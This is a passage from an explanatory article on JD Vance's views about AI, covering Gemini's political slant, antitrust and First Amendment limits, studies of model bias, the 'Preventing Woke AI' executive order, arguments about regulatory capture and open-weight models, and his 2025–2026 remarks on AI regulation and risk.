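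A breakup would probably not change what Gemini produces. At RemedyFest, Vance had asked whether Google needed to own YouTube. If Google sold YouTube, or the Chrome browser the DOJ wanted it to sell, the same engineers would still train Gemini on much the same data and tune it the same way.

Google's reach is a better argument for Vance's position. Google can put Gemini in front of people through its other products, and the senators noted that it was adding the model to Google Messages a week after the release. A smaller company would have fewer ways to do this, so its mistakes and politics would affect fewer people. But breaking up one company only makes information more varied if its rivals' models have different political leanings, and most of them do not. Google also withdrew its image feature in three weeks without a regulator's order, because the public was ridiculing it.

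Antitrust law gives Vance little help, because political slant is not an antitrust violation. A lawyer could argue that a monopolist has let its product's quality decline and that slanted answers are a form of low quality, but a judge would then have to decide what an unslanted answer looks like. That argument would be especially difficult with Gemini, because it trailed ChatGPT in early 2024. The two federal cases that Google lost concerned its contracts and advertising software.

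The Constitution is a further obstacle. On July 1, 2024, four weeks after the senators' letter, the Supreme Court ruled in *Moody v. NetChoice* on the Texas and Florida laws about removing posts. The justices sent the cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, but Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion explained why Texas would probably lose over Facebook's main feed and YouTube's homepage. Texas wanted to correct what it considered a skew against conservatives. Kagan wrote that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance".

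Kagan's reasoning does not protect Google from all breakups. In a footnote, she distinguished an older case in which the court had upheld rules making cable companies carry local broadcasters. The government's aim there was to keep the broadcasters in business, and when its interest is in competition and not in altering speech, "the prospects of permissible regulation are entirely different." A judge could therefore break up Google over exclusive contracts, but an administration that sought a breakup because Google was progressive would have a much harder time in court. Vance gave both reasons, sometimes in the same sentence, and Google's lawyers would quote the political one.

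The Verge called antitrust threats over moderation "a direct affront to the First Amendment". That is too strong for a senator's post, which did not order anyone to do anything. The objection is stronger against an official who can start an investigation or who works with people who can.

*Moody* is also less settled for AI than for social media. Three of the nine justices did not join Kagan's opinion, and one of them, Clarence Thomas, thought its discussion of particular feeds unnecessary. Amy Coney Barrett, who joined it, asked in a separate opinion whether a human being makes an expressive choice protected by the First Amendment when a platform's owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts those are. Gemini's images raise a similar difficulty. Google could defend its choice to show a range of people as expression. But it said that it never meant to show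 a black George Washington, and it would be odd for the company to claim such an image as its protected speech after apologizing for it as a malfunction.

### Evidence of slant in AI models

Vance's broader claim, that AI models lean left, has decent evidence behind it. The evidence against Google in particular is weaker.

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. They showed the answers, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans, who compared them in pairs and judged their slant. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) puts the number of judgments at 180,126. On 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reported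 that Republicans perceived a leftward slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven.

Google's models were perceived as the least slanted and were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times as large. Musk's xAI, which advertises its commitment to unbiased answers, had the second most left-leaning models. These results don't show what Gemini was like in February 2024, and Google may have fixed it because of the scandal. But they are evidence against the idea that the biggest company must have the most biased model.

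The study measured perceptions, and Hall acknowledged that a wrong answer can seem neutral and a correct one biased. To limit this problem, the researchers mostly chose questions about values. They also found that when they instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant in the answers, especially Republicans.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer as one that people on both sides of an issue approve of about equally, and as much as possible. They gave five models 200 questions on 20 divisive issues from Reddit, many of them angry or loaded. Then 7,434 Americans stated their own positions and rated answers without knowing which model had written them. Scores range from 0, if everyone strongly disagreed with the statement "I approve of this AI response", to 1, if everyone strongly agreed.

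| Model | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini (Google) | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT (OpenAI) | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama (Meta) | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok (xAI) | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, instructed to present both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Gemini again leaned left less than OpenAI's model, though this time it was not neutral. A Google research program partly funded the work. The most interesting result for Vance's argument is that Grok was nearly even between the two sides, but conservatives liked it no better than GPT, and liberals liked it much less. The lean also varied by subject. On school vouchers and free speech protection for hate speech, most of the models' ordinary answers pleased conservatives more.

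Part of the slant may come from the models' training data. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites Ceron and colleagues (2025), who classified the political content in models' English training data and found that most of it leaned left. If so, a company could produce a left-leaning model without anyone there wanting one, and so could each of the smaller companies that a breakup created. The same paper describes an experiment that supports Vance's worry about elections, in which Trump supporters leaned more toward Biden after debating with a chatbot (Potter and colleagues, 2024). Vance was right that these systems can move political opinions, though the effect in an experiment may not carry over to an election.

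### Ideological bias as government policy

As Vice President, Vance returned to the subject at the AI Action Summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. One of his four main points was that AI "must remain free from ideological bias", according to Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He reminded the audience of image generators "trying to tell us that George Washington was black", or that America's soldiers in the First World War were women. He said people laughed at this now, but the lesson was that the Trump administration would ensure that AI systems developed in America were free from ideological bias and never restricted free speech. He did not name Google in that passage or call for a breakup.

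In *The Veep Speaks AI, but to whom?*, Mannes doubted that a perfectly neutral AI could exist and pointed out that Vance had asked for limited regulation in the same speech. Vance's promises of unbiased AI and limited regulation conflict, because to ensure that every American model is unbiased, the government would have to define bias and inspect private companies' products for it.

On May 28, 2025, Vance told a Bitcoin conference in Las Vegas that people sometimes described cryptocurrency as a fundamentally right-leaning technology and AI as a fundamentally left-leaning one. Crouse (2025), in *JD Vance at Bitcoin Event Weighs In*, took the remarks as a sign of a growing ideological divide in the industry. Vance presented the idea as something people say, so the remark does not establish his own settled view. The idea also differs from his complaint about Gemini. A company can correct bad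 tuning, but changing the owners or engineers would achieve little if the technology itself leaned left.

Trump turned the complaint into policy on July 23, 2025, with an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It unmistakably describes the Gemini case but names neither Gemini nor Google. Trump wrote that "one major AI model" had changed the race or sex of "the Pope, the Founding Fathers, and Vikings", the same three examples that Lummis's office had listed in a press release a year earlier. Trump blamed training that put diversity requirements ahead of accuracy. Raghavan had given a less sinister explanation for much the same facts, a failure to allow for exceptions.

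Under the order, federal agencies may buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks these terms and fails to fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

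The White House budget director issued the detailed instructions on December 11, 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their policies (Government Executive, 2025). In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance for its own purchases and noted that agencies must write the principles into all new orders for language models.

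Critics objected that a government demand for neutrality is itself political control of speech. *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government encourages tech giants* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Star, described the order as the first explicit attempt by the US government to shape the ideological behavior of AI. Axios (2025) called the government the technology industry's biggest buyer and predicted that companies would have to weigh content decisions against "the whims of the Trump administration". Hall, a researcher on the 2025 study, wrote in *AI's Political Architecture*, in the newsletter freesystems, that the administration had not yet explained how its effort to free AI from bias would measure bias or avoid sliding into government censorship.

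Trump answered this in the order itself, writing that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" how companies' AI models work on the private market, but that it had an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. This is a serious reply, because Texas tried to control what private platforms showed to everyone, while the order sets terms for what the government buys for its own use. Vendors can also satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their ideological judgments, for example in the standing instructions they give a model, so a company could apparently keep a slant if it was willing to admit it.

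The reply is weaker on two points. Diversity, equity and inclusion is the only ideology the order names, so a vendor can easily guess which slant will get it into trouble. Companies may also use the same model for the government and everyone else. Stray and colleagues wrote that AI companies had responded to the order by tuning their models against various tests of neutrality. Those changes seem likely to carry over to the public versions. If they do, the government will have influenced the answers ordinary users get without passing a law that users or companies could challenge, as NetChoice did in Texas.

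## The July 2024 hearing: AI regulation and the largest companies

On July 11, 2024, four days before Trump chose him as his running mate, Vance spoke at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on data privacy and AI. He put all his questions to Morgan Reed of the App Association, who had just criticized the FTC's merger form. Vance explained why he thought AI regulation could end up protecting Big Tech.

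Vance began by accepting that AI is dangerous. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's official record, he said a number of issues worried him and gave the example of more believable chatbots, which could help predators reach children online. He had already co-sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act, which suggests the concern was sincere.

He also worried that people were using this legitimate concern to justify "preemptive over regulation", which would "entrench the tech incumbents that we already have" and keep out new companies. He had noticed that chief executives of larger technology companies, with "advantaged positions in AI", often described terrible dangers and urged Congress to regulate as quickly as possible. He said that if Congress acted "under duress from the current incumbents", the rules would benefit those companies and not the American consumer.

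Vance named no company or bill. His argument was about regulatory capture, in which companies shape their own regulation to their advantage. He objected to hasty rules written under pressure, but this objection did not rule out careful ones.

Reed agreed, calling this the normal behavior of any company with "significant compliance resources", and said Congress should look at real harms. His members would have to pay for new rules, so his agreement is not strong evidence. Minutes earlier, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had described nearly the opposite kind of lobbying. She told Senator Amy Klobuchar that some Big Tech companies wanted regulators to ignore how they trained their models and look only at the output. Kak thought this served only those companies' interests.

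Vance then asked which states had handled data privacy well. He said that states sometimes do something "really smart" and sometimes something "very stupid", but that Congress can learn from both before it imposes a national system. Reed recommended the model that Virginia and five other states had adopted. He wanted Congress to apply one version everywhere to avoid "31 flavors of a privacy bill".

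### Open-weight models and left-wing bias

Vance's admirers soon also credited him with saying "The solution is open source" at the hearing. VentureBeat could not find the line in the transcript in July 2024, and it is not among his remarks in the official record. It seems to come from his post on X in early March 2024, around the time of his Fox News interview about Gemini. He wrote that one of AI's biggest risks was that partisans would use it to spread left-wing bias, and offered open source as the remedy.

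The post was part of a quarrel between two investors, Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla, in which Vance sided with Andreessen. Andreessen, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had accused Khosla of lobbying to ban open-source AI research. Khosla replied by asking whether Andreessen would "open source the Manhattan Project" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). Khosla's firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI, which keeps its leading models closed.

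The AI models that politicians call open source are usually open-weight models. The developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Someone who dislikes the political slant of a model's answers can retrain it and release a different version. Publishing the weights addresses Vance's complaint about bias better than breaking up Google would, because it gives people outside the company some control over what the model does.

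But publishing a model's weights does not remove its political slant, and most people will use the model without modifying it. In the tests by Stray and colleagues, Meta's open-weight Llama leaned further left than Gemini. Vance's support for open weights also put him in the awkward position of siding with Meta, the best-known American supplier of open-weight models and one of the companies he accused of distorting politics.

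The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #39* complained that Vance dismissed the risks of open-weight models. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot withdraw them, and users, including the predators Vance described at the hearing, can remove the safeguards. The Biden administration was not ready to restrict such models either. In July 2024 the Commerce Department found that "current evidence is not sufficient" to justify limits, though it wanted officials to keep watching for danger, according to O'Brien's (2024) *White House says there’s no need to restrict ‘open source’ AI*.

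### Testing the regulatory capture argument

Vance was right that AI executives had asked for regulation. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models and be able to revoke the licenses. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, endorsed licensing the same month. Both companies could have obtained a license much more easily than a new rival could.

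The argument rests on the cost of compliance. Safety tests, lawyers and paperwork cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one, so they take a bigger share of its money. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, told the Senate that letting a few large corporations dictate AI's future was "among the most dangerous risks for the American people". His firm invests in the companies that would have to compete with those corporations.

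Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), offers some evidence. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology vendors by about 15% just after the law took effect in 2018. The websites were more likely to drop small vendors, and Google and Facebook gained share. Most of the effect faded by the end of that year, but it lasted in advertising.

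Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies. California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have covered only models that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and cost over $100 million to train, plus some expensive modifications of those models. Very few startups spend that much on training. Developers of covered models would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down.

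Reed told the committee that many state privacy laws exempt small businesses but define them differently, so a company has to work out where it qualifies. A single training-cost threshold is much simpler. Startups' better objection to SB 1047 was that it could make companies such as Meta responsible for what others did with their open-weight models. Meta might then stop publishing them, and small companies would lose models they could never afford to train.

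The large companies' reaction to SB 1047 is the best evidence against a simple version of Vance's argument. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the bill, while Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Martin Casado, an a16z partner who invests in the largest companies' challengers, wanted the same result as those companies and wrote that supporters of "common-sense AI regulation" had "breathed a sigh of relief" (Casado, 2024).

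Vance's defenders could reply that incumbents want federal rules they can shape, and OpenAI did say it preferred federal action. That is plausible, and a company can sincerely support regulation in general while opposing every bill that would bind it. But if both supporting and opposing a bill are treated as proof of capture, nothing the companies do could count against the theory. It is more useful to ask what a particular rule would cost a new entrant.

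A danger can also be real even if a company stands to benefit from a rule against it. A drug company may profit when expensive trials keep out its rivals, but untested drugs can still kill people. Opponents of regulation have interests too. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people who wanted to limit open source invoked "the fantasy of existential risk", while Meta was giving its models away. Vance's argument is a good reason to be suspicious of a proposed law, but it cannot settle how dangerous AI is.

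### Strong antitrust and light AI rules

Vance wanted tougher antitrust enforcement but feared early AI regulation. The Center for AI Safety suggested that he opposed Big Tech but did not favor deregulating AI generally. On this reading, his two positions are consistent, because a breakup weakens the incumbents and light rules make them easier to challenge. His concern for new entrants at both RemedyFest and the hearing supports this view.

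VentureBeat hinted at a less flattering explanation, noting Vance's career in venture capital, his backing from Thiel, and the support his remarks might win from companies committed to open-source AI. Investors in startups benefit when the government restrains Google and leaves young companies alone. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz were planning large donations to Trump's campaign and cited Biden's executive order on AI as one reason. But investors also want to sell startups to big companies, and Vance had supported a merger form that could slow those sales, so their interests explain his view of AI rules better than they explain his praise of Khan.

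The Verge emphasized partisan grievance, treating Vance's antitrust threats as an attack on the companies' speech. His March post, in which he named left-wing bias as a leading danger of AI, supports this reading, as do his remarks at the 2025 Bitcoin conference. According to Crouse, Vance conceded there that calling AI left-leaning might be an oversimplification, but said there was truth in it and that "very smart left-wing people in tech" tended to be drawn to AI.

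Partisanship probably explains why Vance attacked Google much more often than Apple or Amazon. It is a weaker explanation for his argument at the hearing, where he did not mention ideology. Senator Ted Cruz, one of Khan's critics, opened the same hearing by warning that European-style rules would leave only Big Tech "with its armies of lawyers and lobbyists". A Republican could fear regulatory capture without wanting to break up companies. Vance differed from Cruz in supporting antitrust enforcement, and the simplest explanation is that he opposed concentrated power.

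### The Paris speech

In Paris in February 2025, Vance made the same argument to foreign leaders but said much less about danger. He told them the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation might "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The Daily Signal (2025) reported that he wanted governments to concentrate on opportunity, though he did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window".

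Vance also said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation very often already had "an incumbent advantage". The newsletter From the New World quoted this passage with approval. He criticized the GDPR for the compliance costs it imposed on small firms. According to The Blaze's *JD Vance vows to implement an 'America First' approach to AI*, he promised that American law would keep "Big Tech, little tech, and all other developers on a level playing field".

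His description of incumbents was already out of date. Altman, the head of OpenAI, had asked the Senate to require licensing in 2023. But at the same summit, he gave Europe advice similar to Vance's, telling Sky News that Europeans "don't have to regulate", Fortune (2025) reported.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the speech's attack on overregulation but disliked its nationalist tone and hints of government intervention in markets. Vance wanted fewer safety rules, but he still expected the government to steer AI toward helping American workers and away from ideological bias.

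### State AI laws

At the 2024 hearing, Vance said that Congress could learn from the states. The Trump administration has since tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 congressional Republicans proposed blocking most state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision from a budget bill. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. He asked them to leave child safety laws in place, which is consistent with the concern Vance had raised about predators.

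Vance's remark concerned data privacy and is compatible with an eventual national standard. Reed had recommended such a standard, a federal law modeled on the best state ones. But a ten-year ban would have ended the states' experiments before Congress had passed a law, leaving much less to learn from. Although Trump made the decision, and David Sacks, then his AI adviser, argued for it more prominently than Vance did, the policy Vance has served under is hard to reconcile with his remark.

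### Vance on AI's dangers, 2025–2026

As vice president, Vance began to talk about other harms. In late 2025 he contrasted AI that finds new cures for diseases with OpenAI's plan to allow erotica. According to Gizmodo, he said that if AI was helping people come up with "increasingly weird porn, that's bad". The following summer he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI would "unleash a lot of wealth creation". *AI Should Answer to Users, Not Washington* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) described his remarks as a stark warning. It was unclear what he would do about AI's effect on jobs. The Atlantic's *J. D. Vance’s AI Doctrine* (2026) quoted Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, who was not surprised that the administration had no plan, because no other country seemed to have a thought-out one either.

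Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported on September 2, 2026, that Vance was uneasy about the personification of AI. Ten days later, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that humans might lose control of AI and called for slower development. According to 凤凰网's Chinese report *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026), he proposed independent oversight of how companies build models, industry-wide regulation and an international agreement. Altman and Elon Musk supported him.

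Vance responded on September 14 with the suspicion he had voiced in 2024. In a clip that Rupar (2026) posted, he said he felt "a little bit weird" about so many frontier companies, the developers of the most advanced models, "begging the government to regulate them", and that it seemed "a bit of a trojan horse". IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) noted that he did not explain what he thought the companies would gain. He said that the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to "regulate smartly" and stay ahead of China, and that Congress and the White House should agree on an approach. Trump was much more dismissive that day, calling the concerns a "hoax", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”* (2026).

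In an interview on the *All-In* podcast that week, Vance was more careful about Amodei. Everyone he knew had told him that Amodei was earnest and that "it's not about regulatory capture", according to Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026). This concession left Vance needing another reason to reject Amodei's advice, and he said, "If you're building Frankenstein, stop." If it was too late for that, he said, the companies should build defenses.

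It is fair to ask why Amodei's company was still building what he feared. A company that stops alone may fall behind rivals who carry on, so someone in Amodei's position might want a rule that binds everyone. Vance also complained that Anthropic's newest models could help hackers while companies desperate for defensive tools could not get access to them. Deciding who gets access is difficult for a developer because a model that finds flaws for defenders to patch can also find them for attackers.

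In *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, Galbraith (2026) dismissed this half-skeptical stance as an act that other Republicans could copy as they moved beyond Trump. Vance had political reasons to sound worried, but he had been raising at least some dangers since the 2024 hearing, well before the September dispute.

On September 29 Trump announced that he and a large group of AI leaders had signed a voluntary accord that would include internal and external reviews of the technology. He praised their "self-policing". *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists the heads of Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among the guests at the White House. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for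 working with AI companies instead of regulating them. His 2024 warning also applies to the accord, since large companies can influence a voluntary agreement at least as easily as a law.

After the meeting Vance said that killer robots taking over nuclear weapons was "just not gonna happen". He called the models' hacking ability their "most obvious negative use case" so far, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026). He wanted to rely first on competition and existing product liability law, under which people can sue over harmful products, and to add rules if those failed. He said careful, deliberate regulation could make people safer. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful without a licensing system that might favor incumbents, but courts usually act after someone has been hurt, which is a serious weakness if an AI-assisted attack could do enormous damage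 at once.

Vance's view of which dangers mattered changed more than his view of what to do about them. In 2024 he talked about predators and political bias, and in Paris he mostly dismissed safety concerns. By September 2026 he accepted that the most advanced models posed a serious security risk, though he still rejected the idea that AI might take over. Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026) reported on October 2 that he had compared the alarm about AI, and the attempts to regulate it, to the authorities' response to the COVID-19 pandemic.
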